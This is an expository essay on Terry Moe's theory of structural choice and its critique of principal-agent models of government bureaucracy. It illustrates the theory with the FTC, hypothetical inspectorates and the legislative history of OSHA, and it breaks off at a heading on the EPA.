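# The politics of structural choice: how political conflict shapes government agencies, and what that means for principal-agent models of bureaucracy

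## Agencies as agents: the models of the 1970s and 1980s

Structural choice is the decision about what form a government agency takes: where it sits in the government, who leads it, how it hires and fires, what procedures it must follow, and who may review or overrule its work. The politics of structural choice is the contest over those decisions. Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford University, set out the best-known theory of it from 1989 onwards, drawing almost entirely on American cases. He was writing against an established view, which he had helped to develop, that an agency is an agent, roughly as a broker or a builder is, and that elected politicians are the principals who give it work to do. His theory is hard to follow without knowing that earlier view.

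### Who makes an agency, and who can direct it

Congress creates most American agencies by passing a law that identifies a problem, assigns it to an agency, and sets the tasks and standards that make up the agency's mandate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, was created under a 1970 statute. Presidents can also create agencies by order, within limits. President Nixon formed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that same year from parts of existing departments, under a reorganization plan that Congress allowed to stand. Even agencies created this way depend on Congress for their money and most of their legal powers.

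Once an agency exists, all three branches of government can influence what it does. The president appoints its leaders, usually with the Senate's consent, can dismiss most of them, and can issue executive orders. Congress sets the agency's budget, holds hearings, and can rewrite its mandate. Courts hear suits from people who think the agency has broken the law or ignored the evidence. Pierce's *Political Controls*, a chapter on administrative law, ranks the courts well behind the president and Congress in their control over what agencies do. Presidents have traditionally had less power to dismiss the heads of independent commissions, which are run by several members with fixed terms whom presidents could remove only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Foote recounts that critics in the 1980s attacked these commissions as both unconstitutional and accountable to nobody.

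A new law must get past several veto points, which are people or bodies that can block it. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. Committees are also veto points in practice, because a bill that a committee declines to take up seldom reaches a vote. These veto points make an agency's mandate durable. They also make it hard for politicians to correct an agency that departs from its mandate, because a corrective law must get past the same veto points.

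### The principal-agent model

Economists developed the principal-agent model for private dealings. A principal arranges for someone else, the agent, to do something that benefits the principal and takes effort from the agent, when the principal cannot easily and fully hold the agent to his promise.

When a homeowner hires a roofer, the roofer can inspect the roof and learn whether it needs a patch or a full replacement, but the owner doesn't know. This is hidden information. The owner is also at work during the job and can't see whether the roofer does the layers under the tiles properly, which is hidden action. A leak the following winter is only weak evidence of bad work, because an unusually bad storm could also have caused it. The owner can tie part of the payment to results or pay a surveyor to inspect, but both remedies are imperfect and cost money, so a sensible owner will accept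 some slack.

The principal-agent model applies easily to government. An agency that regulates pollution knows more than Congress about what a given standard would cost a steel mill, and Congress cannot watch how hard the inspectors push. The agency's staff may also have aims of their own. Congress cannot offer a bonus for clean air, but it can reward and punish the agency through budgets and appointments and monitor it through hearings. Voters delegate to politicians in the same way, as do politicians to agency heads and agency heads to inspectors.

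*The New Economics of Organization* (Moe 1984) was one of the main works that brought this apparatus into political science. The "new economics" is research on why people set up firms and hierarchies when they could trade in markets, and the principal-agent model is one of its tools. A year later, *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics* (Bendor and Moe 1985) outlined a new formal framework, so Moe had built formal models of bureaucracy himself before he criticized such models.

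### From runaway bureaus to congressional control

These tools were supposed to answer whether anybody controls the bureaucracy at all. A common view in the 1970s was that nobody does. One family of theories, which Miller and Moe took up in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, blamed the growth of government on bureaucrats who maximize their budgets. Another view was that regulators acted independently of Congress. Its supporters noted that Congress rarely held oversight hearings and approved budgets and appointments with little scrutiny, and that its members knew little about what agencies did. The "abdication hypothesis", which Postell (2023) describes, is one explanation of why legislators would allow this. It holds that they care more about re-election than about control over policy, so they are fairly indifferent to what agencies decide.

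The favorite example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. During the 1970s it went after oil companies, cereal makers, used-car dealers, undertakers and television advertising aimed at children. In 1979 Congress held hostile hearings on the agency, and it later curbed the agency's powers. To most observers, Congress seemed to have realized late that the agency was out of control.

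In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran interpreted the same events in the opposite way. They pointed out that hearings would be rare and perfunctory if agencies ignored Congress, but also if agencies already did as Congress wished, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. The hearings therefore cannot show which explanation is correct, and one has to look at what the agency did and who its overseers were.

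Weingast and Moran found that the overseers had changed. Between 1976 and 1977 the Senate subcommittee responsible for the FTC shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had sat on it before. Weingast and Moran measured its leanings by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby, gives legislators for their votes. These scores alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. From 1977 to 1979 the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26, while that of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. On this reading, the FTC had been following the wishes of consumer activists in the Senate all along, and in the 1979 hearings new overseers were undoing the policies of the old ones while the agency was still handling cases begun under the old ones. Weingast and Moran's statistics for 1964 to 1976 fit this reading. When the subcommittee was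 more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer credit law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses.

This is good evidence against the idea that the FTC ignored Congress, but weaker evidence that Congress controlled it. The caseload figures stop in 1976, just before the turnover that would have provided the sharpest test, so their article predicts, but does not show, the steep fall in consumer cases that the theory implies for the following years. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran 1983) gave the argument its full academic form by comparing two hypotheses, and the one it supported became known as the congressional dominance thesis. In *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, his 1984 article on the Securities and Exchange Commission, Weingast conceded that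 he had "argued an extreme view" and presented a more moderate "shared-influence" hypothesis alongside it.

Moe criticized the thesis in "Congressional Controls of the Bureaucracy" (1987). According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, he credited the school with moving toward a general theory of political institutions but objected that its members assume congressional control and illustrate how it might work, which shows only that control is possible. He also doubted that Congress's tools for control are effective. Cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too laxly will reduce enforcement further. The threat of a new statute is weak because statutes are so hard to pass. The president makes appointments, and Congress mostly accepts his choices. An agency also has to satisfy the White House, the president's budget office and its own internal factions.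 When the committee and the floor disagree, it is unclear whose wishes count as "congressional".

Moe's rival account of the FTC treats Nixon as the main influence. The commission had long provided jobs for political friends. After a damaging report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's group, Nixon appointed two reforming chairmen in succession, who cleared out the patronage staff and turned the agency toward consumer protection. Many members of Congress resisted the loss of jobs to hand out. Nixon's presidency falls within the period that Weingast and Moran's statistics cover, and senators' scores alone cannot separate the senators' influence from that of the president's appointees. Weingast and Moran can partly reply that the subcommittee's activists held hearings on topics that later became FTC investigations. But the senators and Nixon's chairmen may well have wanted much the same thing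 for several years, and if so, the episode cannot show which of them the agency was obeying.

### Controls set in advance

Someone who believes in political control can accept much of what Moe said about weak threats. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast (the same Weingast) did so that same year, but they argued that the control happens earlier. "Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control" is the most influential statement of the agent picture and the one that matters most for what follows. Its hypothesis, as quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, is that much of administrative law exists "for the purpose of helping elected politicians retain control of policymaking". Lawyers usually explain hearings, comment periods and written records as ways to protect citizens or to get decisions right. The three did not deny this, but they thought politicians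 also used such rules to control an agency from the start.

The principal in this theory is the enacting coalition, the legislators and president whose agreement passed the statute, and the agent is the bureau that has to carry it out. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, the 1989 sequel by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, explains why the coalition cannot simply wait for the agency to misbehave and then correct it. Their argument uses two dimensions, but one is enough to show how it works.

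Suppose that the strictness of a pollution rule runs from 0 to 100 and that there is currently no rule, which counts as 0. The House wants 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own number. They agree on 45, but the agency then writes a rule at 60. The House and the Senate would both prefer to return to 45, but the president would veto the change because 60 is closer to what he wants. Ignoring veto overrides, any rule between 30 and 70 is safe from legislation, even if everyone sees exactly what the agency has done, because the president would block a return to 45 from a higher rule and the House would block a return from a lower one.

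Suppose the agency then overshoots to 80. All three want to bring policy down, but the president will not sign a law that sets it below 60, because 60 is as far from his ideal as 80 is. The new law therefore falls somewhere between 60 and 70, and the bargain at 45 cannot be restored. McCubbins and colleagues note that this result depends on the game being played only once, and that repeated dealings could produce more complicated patterns. They also expect Congress to care more about structure than the president does, because he can fire agency heads without anyone's approval.

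If punishment afterwards cannot restore the deal, the coalition has to protect it beforehand. Often the coalition cannot write the policy into the statute in detail, because the right standard depends on facts that are technical or still changing. But its members know whose interests they want to count, so they write rules about who gets heard and with what evidence, and about the consequences for the agency if it disregards them.

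The burden of proof is the simplest case. A drug company must show that a drug is safe before selling it, while under the law at the time, somebody had to show that a chemical was dangerous before the government could stop it. Whoever carries the burden tends to lose when the science is unsettled, so the rule for drugs favors patients and the rule for chemicals favors manufacturers, though neither mentions a policy outcome. Money and judicial review work in a similar way. An agency needs to rely on industry for its facts if it has a small budget and faces a demanding standard in court, but not if it can pay for its own research, can subsidize poorly organized groups to take part, and faces lenient judges.

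Delay is another instrument of control. In formal rulemaking, the most demanding standard procedure, the agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite views, hold a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, and publish a record that supports its conclusion with substantial evidence. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the slowness people usually complain about has a purpose. It prevents the agency from presenting the coalition with a fait accompli, and it gives coalition members time to hear from their constituents and step in while the original bargain is still the status quo. The constituents also do most of the monitoring. An earlier article by McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz had compared this kind of oversight to a fire alarm that citizens pull when they notice a problem, as opposed to a police patrol.

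On this argument, an agency's design should have three features. Its procedures should reproduce the political pressures present at enactment, so that the interests active in the original fight keep a voice. They should stack the deck in favor of the groups the coalition meant to benefit. They should also run on autopilot, meaning that when those groups change their minds, the agency's policy changes with them without a new statute.

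Their main example is the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which courts read as requiring the EPA to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already clean. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the enacting coalition had not anticipated this reading and could not undo it, because by then at least one holder of a veto preferred the new policy. In 1977 Congress instead tightened the EPA's procedures to guard against further surprises, requiring a more elaborate written record and a clearer statement of the reasons for each decision. The case fits the theory well, but McCubbins and colleagues chose it to illustrate their model, and one such case is a weak test.

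Later tests have not supported parts of the theory. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Steven Balla studied the reform of Medicare's payments to physicians. The deck-stacking idea implies that the agency should have been most responsive to the doctors whom the reform was supposed to benefit, but it responded more to those who expected to lose money. Balla noted that Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means. Woods surveyed state administrators and found that where regulatory analysis was required, especially cost-benefit tests, they perceived elected politicians as having less influence over the content of rules. This is a correlation based on administrators' perceptions, so it is limited evidence, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

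### What the models assume about the principal

All of this work attributes the problem to the agency, which knows more than its principal or has different goals. Some critics thought the models left out politics. Rodriguez (1994), in *The Positive Political Dimensions of Regulatory Reform*, called the new economics of organization "seriously flawed" for failing to confront how politics and law enable and constrain the actors it studies. Moe more specifically challenged three assumptions the models make about the principal.

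One assumption of these models is that the principal is unified. By 1989, McCubbins and colleagues explicitly allowed the House, the Senate and the president to want different policies and to be tempted to pressure the agency after making a deal. But in their model all of these politicians are better off if the deal holds, so each accepts limits on its own opportunism and none wants the deal to fail.

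This is close to a further assumption, that the principal wants the agency to work. In the theory, delay and hearings are drawbacks worth accepting to keep policy on course, and greater efficiency, all else equal, means more output for the constituents the policy serves. A homeowner may be stingy or inattentive, but he doesn't want the roof to leak. A company that fought a safety law and lost may want the agency that enforces it to fail, and if the company's allies in Congress had enough votes to hold up the bill, they may have helped design the agency.

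The models also assume that the principal stays in office. In the pollution example, the House, the Senate and the president have the same ideal points before and after the agency acts, with no election in between. The procedures guard mainly against the agency (later writers call this bureaucratic drift) and the courts, and hardly at all against a new majority with other ideas (coalitional drift). The autopilot works when the favored groups change their minds, but not when their enemies win. In *The Political Economy of Law* (2005), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast widened the theory, describing procedures as a way to shape the decisions of future elected officials as well. The 1980s version, the one available to Moe, assumed that the people who wrote the contract would always be around to enforce it. Politicians who expect to lose power have a reason to make an agency hard for anyone to steer,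 including themselves, while a homeowner hiring a roofer has no such reason.

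## Moe's theory of structural choice, 1989 to 1994

In two chapters, Moe explained why politicians would do this. *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* appeared in Chubb and Peterson's *Can the Government Govern?* (1989), a book about whether American institutions could still hold organized interests in check. The chapter's thesis is that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." *The Politics of Structural Choice* (1990) developed the argument into a general theory of public bureaucracy.

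De Figueiredo (2001) points out in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* that Moe was criticizing public administration scholarship as well as principal-agent models. Scholars of public administration had long taught that politicians set policy and administrators carry it out impartially, and they wanted agencies to imitate well-run firms. On that view, an awkwardly designed agency is a mistake that a better-informed designer would have avoided. Moe thought agencies usually had awkward features because someone had asked for them.

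### What a group would want if it could not lose

Moe starts with interest groups, writing that "structural politics is interest group politics". Most voters have no opinion on whether an inspector's decision should go to an appeals board, and few legislators have a strong one. The groups whose money or safety depends on the answer do care, so they work out what to ask for, and legislators respond.

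Suppose an association of tenants persuades Congress, over landlords' objections, to create an agency that inspects rented housing. If the tenants and their allies were certain to control the government forever, the association would face only the problem that the principal-agent theorists described. It wants dangerous buildings repaired, but it can't tell a dangerous boiler from one that is merely old. Detailed rules for inspectors would reflect that ignorance, but inspectors left alone might pick the easy cases or be lenient with landlords they had come to like.

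Moe argues that the group would look for the right kind of bureaucrat and then give that person reasonable autonomy. Professionals are the obvious choice because they are predictable. An engineer has learned the same standards as other engineers and has a reputation among them to lose, so the association can predict fairly well what she will do with a boiler it knows nothing about. Detailed rules would only get in her way.

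In Moe's theory, a group with secure power would build an agency much like the one a management textbook would recommend, with a broad mandate, an expert staff and few procedures. The principal-agent model describes this group quite well. The rest of the theory explains why groups with less secure power build different kinds of agencies.

### Designing for the day the other side wins

The owner of a firm keeps it until he sells it, but public authority attaches to offices, and whoever wins the offices may use it. The tenants can create the inspectorate, but if the landlords' allies win the next election, they can legally direct it, cut its budget or use it for other purposes. In a passage that de Figueiredo quotes, Moe says of such a group that "it does not own what it creates". Moe calls the chance of losing power in this way political uncertainty, and he regards it as built into democracy.

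The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer law against lenders, shows what can happen when control of an agency changes hands. According to *Administrative Sabotage*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, the bureau's new leaders during President Trump's first term assigned political staff to shadow bureau chiefs whom the civil service laws protected. They withdrew, suspended or delayed major rules on payday lending, overdraft fees and student loan servicing. They also had the bureau support a constitutional challenge to its own structure.

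A group that foresees this will try to insulate its agency by adding design features that make it harder for politicians to direct. In an invented example, an uninsulated inspectorate is worth 100 a year to tenants when their allies hold office and nothing when the landlords' allies do. An insulated inspectorate is clumsier, so it is worth only 70 a year when the tenants' allies govern, but it is still worth 60 when the landlords' allies do. If each side is equally likely to hold office, the uninsulated agency is worth an average of 50 a year to the tenants and the insulated one 65. The tenants do better with insulation if they expect their allies to govern less than two thirds of the time. If their allies were certain to govern every year, the tenants would lose 30 a year by insulating.

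The 1989 chapter lists the devices that a winning group can use. Each one takes away some of the group's own control along with its opponents', but the specific drawbacks differ.

| Device | How it protects the agency later | What it costs the group now |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed legislation that fixes the mandate and the decision procedures | Hostile leaders cannot easily reinterpret the task or skip steps | The agency adapts slowly to new facts, and legislators settle details that its staff understand better |
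| Still more reliance on professionals | Professionals defend their autonomy and resist political interference | They resist the group's requests too |
| Few political appointees, with little power | A new president changes less by changing people | A friendly president can also change less |
| No formal provisions for extra political oversight | Opponents in Congress have fewer occasions to reverse decisions | The group's allies lose the same occasions to correct a lax agency |
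| A safe location in the government | Hostile superiors have less reach over the agency | Related programs may sit in different places and work together badly |
| Court-like decision-making | New leaders must justify changes with evidence that judges will accept | Decisions take longer and cost more, and opponents can contest each one |

A secure group hires engineers because they know about boilers and behave predictably, but an insecure group also values them because they will resist a minister or president who tells them to ignore a boiler. It may therefore hire more of them, and protect them more firmly, than the work requires. In both chapters Moe concludes that uncertainty leads the winning group to favor structures "it would never favor on technical grounds alone".

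Moe argues that veto points protect the devices in a statute just as they protect its mandate, so the landlords' friends could not easily repeal them once in office. The group therefore puts its insulation in the statute and treats the agency's founding as the most important moment. Moe expects much less of this protection where one majority can repeal a law at will, as in a parliamentary system.

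De Figueiredo identified a weakness in Moe's theory that the numbers above also illustrate. Moe writes as if political uncertainty were always present and strong, but it varies by country and by group. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed without interruption for more than three decades after 1955, and in the United States some interests can expect to be in favor more often than others. We would expect groups in such different positions to insulate agencies to different degrees. Moe shows that insecure groups have a reason to insulate agencies, but he says much less about how insecure they must be to do so.

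### What opponents ask for

Besides being a future threat, the landlords have influence while Congress is writing the law. If a committee chairman sympathizes with them, or if the tenants are a few votes short, the tenants have to make concessions on the agency's structure. Moe calls this political compromise. It is the most distinctive part of the theory, because it lets opponents of the agency help design it.

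The opponents want roughly the opposite of what the winners want. They favor structures that make the agency less effective, so the landlords might propose dividing the inspectorate's powers between two departments that work badly together. They want politicians to be able to intervene in the agency's work, so that a landlord can ask a friendly senator for help. They also want appointment and personnel rules that let politicians direct the agency, whereas the tenants wanted few appointees and a protected staff.

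Opponents also want procedures that give them a part in each decision, including rights to present evidence and argument, to appeal and to delay. If an appeal takes a year, a landlord who expects to lose still collects a year's rent from a building that needs repairs. Finally, opponents want the agency to justify its decisions partly by "objective" assessments of their consequences. These assessments take time and money, and give the landlords' lawyers more to attack in court. If the agency must also prove that the benefits exceed the costs, unsettled evidence will favor the landlords.

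The tenants accept these terms because a law without concessions won't pass, and a weak inspectorate, worth 40 to them, is better than none. They can also truthfully tell their members that the statute promises safe homes for everyone, and few members will read the clauses on appeals.

It is harder to see why the landlords would agree. If they had an absolute veto, they would use it to block the inspectorate. To compromise, they would have to be able to delay or weaken the bill but not kill it for good, or fear that the tenants will return after the next election with more votes and a harsher law. They might also accept the bill in exchange for something unrelated. Political uncertainty gives both sides a further reason to settle now.

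The two sides make some of the same demands for different reasons. The tenants wanted court-like procedure to restrain leaders hostile to them, and the landlords want it to slow down leaders friendly to the tenants, so the law may require hearings because both sides asked for them. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would explain the same hearings as a way for the enacting coalition to watch the agency, and a lawyer would say they protect people from wrongful fines. No one can tell from the finished structure alone which explanation is right.

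When the two sides want opposite things, the law may give each side part of what it wants and produce an agency that nobody would have proposed as a whole. For example, if one side wants protected staff and the other wants political direction, the agency could end up with career inspectors who cannot be dismissed, working under appointees who are open to pressure from anyone with influence.

### Why legislators go along

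A legislator who cared about running the government well would object to most of this, but Moe assumes, as the abdication hypothesis does, that legislators care mainly about re-election. In his account, giving up control of the agency suits them. The winning group is pressing them to put its victory out of political reach, and control would be a nuisance because both sides would keep demanding that they use it. Serious oversight also takes time, costs money and is difficult to do well, and most legislators have better things to do.

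Legislators do want what Moe calls "particularized control", the ability to step in for a particular constituent in a particular matter. A congresswoman may have no view on the inspectorate's general policy and still want someone there to take her call when a landlord in her district complains about a fine. The landlords who oppose the bill also want politicians to be able to intervene in the agency, so they will find votes for this even among legislators who supported the bill.

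McCubbins and his colleagues describe legislators who use procedure to keep control of policy. In Moe's account, legislators care little about policy and will trade agency structure for the help of interest groups, so a hearing requirement in a statute may not reflect any legislator's policy goal.

Moe's picture is probably too simple. His own study of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which deals with disputes between employers and unions, contains a counterexample from the presidency. President Reagan ignored the names that business groups suggested for the board and nominated people far more hostile to unions than anyone business had proposed. There are signs that this made business uncomfortable, since it had a settled relationship with the board. The threat to that relationship came from a politician with strong convictions, and legislators can have strong convictions too. If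 many do, interest groups only partly explain what legislators write into statutes.

### The president's extra layer

Moe treated presidents separately. The public holds a president responsible for how the whole government performs, and presidents think about their place in history, so they are harder for a single group to win over. They want a coherent, centrally directed bureaucracy that they control. In that respect, they are the theory's closest match to the principal in principal-agent models.

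This makes the president a threat to the tenants even when he is on their side. He may like the inspectorate and still want to fold it into a larger housing department, or to hold up its rules until his budget office has compared them with those of other agencies. Much of the insulation in the table is therefore meant to protect against presidents, who respond with structure of their own. In 1981 Reagan ordered agencies to send their major rules to the budget office, with an analysis of costs and benefits, before issuing them. The order applied to agencies whose founding statutes did not mention such a review. It also gave business groups one of the things that opponents typically ask for, so this device, too, served more than one purpose.

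The Constitution leaves room for this rivalry because it gives neither Congress nor the president clear authority over the bureaucracy. In *Presidents and the Politics of Structure*, Moe and Wilson (1994) aim to bring the presidency more fully into positive theory, which explains institutions by the aims and opportunities of the people in them. They present the presidency as a powerful institution in its own right and analyze what affects its power relative to other institutions. Veto points give presidents one advantage. A president can change the way agencies work by signing an order, while Congress needs a new statute to reverse the change, and he can veto that statute. The obstacles that protect the tenants' inspectorate from repeal also protect the president's additions to it.

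The contest continues after the founding. Opponents look for openings to impose further structures, the winning group defends the agency, and the president tries to bring it into line with his priorities. The agency's career staff join in because they too face political uncertainty and want to reduce it. Moe nevertheless thought the choices made at the founding normally last longest and matter most. His evidence was a study of three regulators created in the early 1970s, OSHA, the EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

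### Several principals

Moe makes two claims against principal-agent models, which readers often treat as one. The first is that an agency has several principals, and the second is that some of the people who designed it wanted it to fail. The models can accommodate the first claim fairly easily, but the second is a more serious problem for them.

Moe had argued that agencies have several principals before he wrote about structural choice. *Control and Feedback in Economic Regulation* (Moe 1985) studied the balance that the NLRB struck between business and labor. Popular models of regulation attributed an agency's behavior to a single overseer, usually Congress. Moe's statistical analysis included presidents, congressional committees, the courts, the board's own staff and its constituents together, and found that several of these mattered. A model with only one overseer tends to attribute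 the others' influence to that overseer, a complaint Moe also made about the statistics on the Federal Trade Commission.

Most of the principal-agent model still applies under Moe's theory. Inspectors still know more than any of their overseers, who can't watch them all day, and budgets and appointments still work as rewards and punishments. A modeler can add principals to account for political conflict. The 1989 model by McCubbins and his colleagues included the House, the Senate and the president, and the agency's freedom came from conflict among the three.

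The model no longer has a single measure of how badly the agent is behaving. With a homeowner and a roofer, the loss is the gap between what the owner wanted and what he got. In the earlier pollution example, the agency's rule at 60 is 30 away from what the House wanted, 10 from what the Senate and the president each wanted, and 15 from the deal. One can still call the distance from the deal disobedience if the deal was clear and everyone who signed it wanted it carried out.

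### Designers who want failure

The second claim removes that condition. If the landlords' allies supplied the deciding votes, some of those who voted for the housing law hoped the inspectors would achieve little. A slow and timid inspectorate hurts the tenants, but it is what the landlords bargained for.

Moe's theory therefore explains poor performance differently from the principal-agent model. In the principal-agent model, an agency that falls short of its mandate is shirking or has aims of its own, and monitoring it closely enough to prevent this would cost its principal too much. In Moe's theory, the inspectors may be diligent, follow every rule and still inspect only two buildings in five, because the rules leave no time for more. Closer oversight would not help them, and if the landlords' allies run the oversight, it would probably make things worse. The principal-agent model predicts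 that better information should improve the agency, while Moe's theory predicts that performance should improve mainly when the balance of power among the groups changes.

Private dealings have less of this problem, partly because people can walk away from them. A homeowner who dislikes a roofer's terms hires another. The landlords can't opt out of the housing law, because public authority binds losers as well as winners, so the agency's internal arrangements are among the few things left for them to fight over. Moe later centered his criticism on coercion. In *Power and Political Institutions*, he complained that rational choice theory, the school to which he and the principal-agent theorists both belonged, was confused about the relative roles of power and cooperation. He objected that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described the agreement among the winners well but left out the people on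 whom the winners imposed it. The economist Oliver Williamson, who edited the book containing Moe's 1990 chapter, added another difference between public and private organizations. In *Transaction Cost Economics and Organization Theory*, he accepted that private organizations also result from compromise, but argued that competition for customers and capital limits their worst inefficiency.

Even so, much of the principal-agent model remains. Moe's argument begins with an ordinary agency problem, which the tenants still have to solve. The landlords use the same theory in reverse, since anyone who knows which arrangements keep an agent honest and busy also knows which ones to remove. A formal modeler could even represent the conflict as a bargain over results. Suppose the two sides would have settled on inspecting 40 percent of buildings a year. They could write 40 percent into the law, or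 write 100 percent and supply procedures and money for only 40. The immediate result is the same, so on this view the "failure" is an ordinary policy compromise that the statute conceals.

But the two laws would not stay equivalent. Under the second, a friendlier Congress could raise the budget in an ordinary spending bill and move toward the 100 percent the law already requires, and tenants could sue the agency for falling short of it. Landlords could cite the unmet target as proof that the inspectorate doesn't work. Neither side would be arguing about the 40 percent they had actually agreed on, because nobody wrote it down. Using the text of the mandate as the principal's goal in a principal-agent model would mean judging the agency against a target that one side never meant it to reach.

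The second claim is hard to prove. Schlozman's *If It Doesn't Work, Maybe Someone Wants It That Way* extends it to American government in general, arguing that when government fails, an interested group typically did not want it to succeed. Her examples include crop subsidies that came back after a reform and an agency that Congress has barred from maintaining an effective database. In each case, she writes, one can construct a plausible story about who wanted it that way. But one can do that for almost any failure, and Moe himself had complained about such stories when others used them to argue for congressional control. Landlords who ask for an appeals board may be trying to cripple the inspectorate or to protect themselves from unjust fines, and many will want both.

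Moe made a more definite claim about OSHA. In a passage that Williamson quotes, he wrote that people with influence over its design "fully intended" to give it an unworkable structure. Supporting this claim requires knowing who proposed each provision, whether they had opposed the law as a whole, and what they gave up in exchange.

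## How opponents shaped OSHA, the EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission

Of the three agencies, OSHA has the fullest record of who asked for what. *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, by MacLaury, who was the Labor Department's historian, traces the law from its first draft to its signing. Much of it concerns how much power the department would get, which unions and business were fighting over.

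### OSHA and its separate court of appeal

President Johnson asked Congress for a job safety law in January 1968. His bill would have let the Secretary of Labor set standards for 50 million workers and send inspectors into workplaces unannounced, with fines or jail for employers who broke the rules. The unions backed it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, led the campaign against it, and the bill never came to a vote.

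Employers had a grievance against the Labor Department, which in December 1960 had imposed safety rules on federal contractors without hearings or notice. When it held hearings in 1964, more than 100 witnesses, mostly from industry, complained that the rules were illegal and technically poor. In 1967 the department again acted without hearings, this time on uranium mines, where almost a hundred miners had died of lung cancer. The day after a council of federal agencies failed to agree on a radiation limit, the Secretary of Labor announced that he was adopting the strict limit his department had wanted.

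President Nixon's bill of August 1969 took most of the power away from the Labor Department, which would only inspect. A five-member board would set and enforce the standards, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) would do the research. The bill also penalized only willful, flagrant violations, exempted small employers, and would not have taken effect for three years. The Chamber of Commerce now changed sides, mainly because of the board, according to MacLaury. Donnelly (1982), in *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, notes that business had already suggested less power for the Labor Department, a larger role for the states, and a presidentially appointed commission with the final say on enforcement.

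MacLaury's account also helps explain why opponents would agree to an agency at all. Business leaders still disliked the idea of federal inspectors, but they had come to think some kind of law was inevitable. If it was, they had more to gain from shaping it than from opposing it.

Opponents delayed the Democrats' own bills, which resembled Johnson's, until after the November 1970 elections. Senate Republicans then came within two votes of replacing the Democratic bill with Nixon's. With the Senate that evenly split, Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, proposed that the Secretary of Labor set the standards and a separate commission hear appeals from employers and others who disputed the department's enforcement decisions. Senate Democrats and the Nixon administration both accepted this. The House passed a bill that the administration preferred, but liberal committee chairmen chose the members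 who negotiated the final text, and these negotiators adopted the Senate version almost unchanged. Their one significant concession was to drop the Secretary's power to close a plant where workers were in imminent danger.

The unions therefore kept standards and inspections in the Labor Department, and they escaped the exemption for small employers and the three-year wait. In exchange, they gave up control of appeals and the power to close a plant. Of these features, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears the appeals, fits Moe's account of compromise most closely. Those who wanted a body outside the Labor Department had opposed the 1968 bill outright, and they got one when the other side was short of votes. An employer who contests a citation in good faith does not have to correct the hazard until the commission has ruled, so even an unsuccessful appeal gives the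 employer more time.

But none of this shows that the employers wanted the agency to fail. They had twice watched the Labor Department make rules without hearing from them, and a company in that position could reasonably want someone outside the department to judge its case. The Chamber of Commerce called the final law "a substantial victory" for those in industry who wanted fair and effective legislation. That statement could have come from either a lobby that had failed to stop the law or an honest supporter of separate appeals.

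Moe describes OSHA's structure as "ingeniously fragmented" and says business imposed the fragmentation, but this is doubtful for research. The Act set up three permanent bodies, according to OSHA's own history: OSHA, the review commission, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research body placed in HEW. The separation of research from OSHA began with a dispute between departments. In 1966 Labor and HEW could not agree on which of them should run a national program, and Johnson's bill gave Labor the standards and had HEW supply the science. The unions supported that bill enthusiastically. Earlier, the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, had even urged Johnson to adopt a report that wanted the whole health program centered on HEW's Public Health Service. The unions may later have wanted research in the Labor Department along with everything else, but the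 bill they had backed already contained the split.

State plans also came from both sides. Under the Act, a state may run its own program in place of the federal one if the state program is at least as effective. Business had long argued for a larger state role, and Nixon's bill emphasized it, but Johnson's bill had also offered to help states develop their own programs. The two sides disagreed about how much the federal government should do where a state did little.

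Consensus standards, the voluntary standards that industry and engineering bodies agree on among themselves, were closer to a real concession. Nixon's bill relied on them and Democrats objected, but the final Act directed the Secretary of Labor to adopt existing consensus standards within two years, without the usual notice and comment. Unions got a set of rules almost immediately, but industry groups had largely written them. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Act does not require OSHA to keep these standards current, and the vast majority have not changed since OSHA adopted them. If OSHA issues a rule that departs substantially from a consensus standard, it must publish its reasons for thinking the new rule is better.

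The unions worried that a future administration would leave the law unenforced. The Act therefore lets workers or their representatives request an inspection in writing. If the department finds reasonable grounds to believe that a serious hazard exists, it must inspect. If it does not, it must tell the workers so in writing. Moe calls this kind of provision an "agency-forcing" mechanism, and McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would recognize it as a fire alarm. The drawback is that complaints take up inspectors' time, and the workplaces with the most complaints are not necessarily the most dangerous, since workers without a union may not know about the right or may be afraid to use it.

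Donnelly's history makes it hard to call labor the winning group. The AFL-CIO's 1964 platform ran to 24 pages and mentioned worker safety only on page 22, in eleven sentences. Its 1968 platform, presented after Johnson's bill was already before Congress, gave the subject thirteen sentences on page 30. Safety disputes caused at most 1.6 percent of strikes in any year of the 1960s. Donnelly attributes the law to protests by ordinary workers, many directed at their own union officials, at a time when both parties were courting these workers' votes. Labor Department lawyers drafted the first bill in 1967. The organized groups fought over OSHA's structure, much as Moe's theory leads us to expect, but they do not seem to have started the process that led to the law.

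### The EPA and its deadlines

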